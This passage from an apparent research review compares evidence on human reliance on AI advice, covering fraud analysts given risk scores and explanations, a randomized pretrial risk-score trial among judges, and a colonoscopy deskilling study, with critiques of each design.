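They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. They assumed that blocking a legitimate $100 order costs the retailer $80, because the customer may pay another way or never return, and that approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The measure adds up these losses and divides them by the revenue perfect decisions would have brought in.

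Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here, because someone who approved every order would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, approving everything would lose about 13 per cent of the possible revenue, compared with about 9 per cent for analysts who saw the AI's risk score.

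| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Referred to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Details and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Score with explanations (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 57.7–67.3 | 2.6–3.2% |
| Score with random explanations | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |

In the earlier study, analysts were faster but much less accurate with the score than without it, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. In the new study, the score raised accuracy, and explanations brought no measurable benefit. The three explanation methods, taken together, made analysts significantly slower. Analysts also felt more confident with two of the three methods, although their decisions were no better.

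The explanations listed the six details that most influenced the score. Such a list is much harder to check than a path through a maze, so the result fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small design choices can change a study's results. That is probably true, but their experiment can't show which choice mattered. The new measure of revenue can't be the whole explanation, because the findings on plain accuracy changed too. The fraud rate and the option to refer orders changed at the same time, and the analysts had more experience. With three analysts, chance could also have played a large part.

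The experiment also did not vary the sequence of conditions. All three analysts began with the order details, then got the score, and saw explanations last, so practice could have produced some of the improvement that came with the score.

Most of the gain in speed came from a drop in referrals. The team added 600 seconds for each order that an analyst referred to a colleague, so the fall in referrals from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own work got only about 6 seconds faster.

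The lower fraud rate also made the experiment less informative about missed fraud. Each condition had 500 orders, about 75 of them fraudulent at the 15 per cent rate, compared with 150 frauds in the earlier study's explanation conditions. Analysts caught 49 per cent of frauds with the score alone and 38 to 41 per cent with explanations. A drop of that size could be due to chance, but the explanations could also have done serious harm that the study was too small to confirm. Puzzle experimenters avoid this problem by making errors common, which makes their tasks less realistic.

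### Risk scores in a courtroom

Amarasinghe's analysts were reviewing old orders. A field trial goes further by changing what professionals see while they make decisions that take effect.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to release people who had been arrested and on what terms. For a random selection of cases, the judge received risk scores calculated from the person's age and criminal history. Across 1,891 cases, providing the scores had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

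Scores were provided for a random selection of cases, so the trial can establish the effect of providing them in that court. Comparing decisions before and after a court adopted the scores could not isolate this effect, because crime, laws and judges also change over time. But judges in the trial saw both kinds of case. If they learned from the scores which features to look for and applied this to cases without scores, the trial would understate the scores' effect. Within-subjects puzzle experiments have the same carryover problem.

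The small effect doesn't prove that judges underrelied on the scores, because it is reasonable to pay little attention to weak advice. In a further analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that the algorithm alone would generally have made worse decisions than the judge.

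Nobody can calculate an overreliance rate for these judges, because nobody knows what the people they detained would have done if released. Hospital records have the same gap, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, because doctors usually order further tests only when they suspect a disease. Providing advice at random doesn't reveal these missing outcomes. Researchers have to make assumptions about them or limit their conclusions to what the data can support.

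### Endoscopists after routine AI use

An overreliance rate measures what people do while they have advice. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' unaided work after they began using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the video, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

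The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The difference was 6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other causes are harder to rule out because no comparison centre went without AI throughout. One critic, Venet Osmani, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or rushed doctors might miss more growths even if they had not come to depend on AI.

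The examinations done with AI provide another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had the software. Lost skill could explain this drop if it outweighed the help from the AI, but so could a busier clinic or patients with fewer adenomas.

The study therefore shows that detection fell, which makes lost skill a possibility worth testing. A better test would introduce the software at randomly chosen times in different centres, because the centres that did not yet have it would show what happened without AI over the same months. The ordering-puzzle experiments randomly assigned access to hints, but they measured learning over less than an hour, which is very different from losing a skill built up over years.

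### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

| Question | Puzzles | Professionals | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does wrong advice lower accuracy? | Yes, in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Yes, in Qazi's trial; Dratsch's results point the same way | Same direction |
| Does time pressure increase reliance? | Yes for AI-before, between people | Slightly, in the pathology experiment | Same direction, with different measures |
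| Do explanations help? | Yes, when they are easy to check | No measurable benefit for fraud analysts | Compatible, since their explanations were hard to check |
| Does paying for accuracy matter? | Yes, in the maze experiments | Not measurably for radiologists | Different results |
| Can people with AI beat both the AI and people alone? | Yes, on the alien puzzles | Not on average among radiologists | Different results |
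| Do the same people overrely on other days and tasks? | Unknown beyond one session | Unknown | No comparison |

These results agree with those from logic puzzles mostly in direction. The two clearest differences both involve radiologists, whose judgements, unlike puzzle answers, couldn't be settled by checking a list of rules. This could explain both differences, but radiologists and puzzle solvers differ in so many other ways that these studies can't confirm it.

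None of these experiments tested the same people on both a puzzle and their own work. Researchers could ask radiologists to treat fictional aliens in a puzzle one week and rate old mammograms the next, with the same share of wrong AI advice in each. If the radiologists who followed the most wrong advice in the puzzle also followed the most on the mammograms, a person's reliance on AI in a puzzle would help predict their reliance at work. Otherwise, puzzle results might still hold for groups, but an employer couldn't use them to decide which radiologists need help with AI advice.
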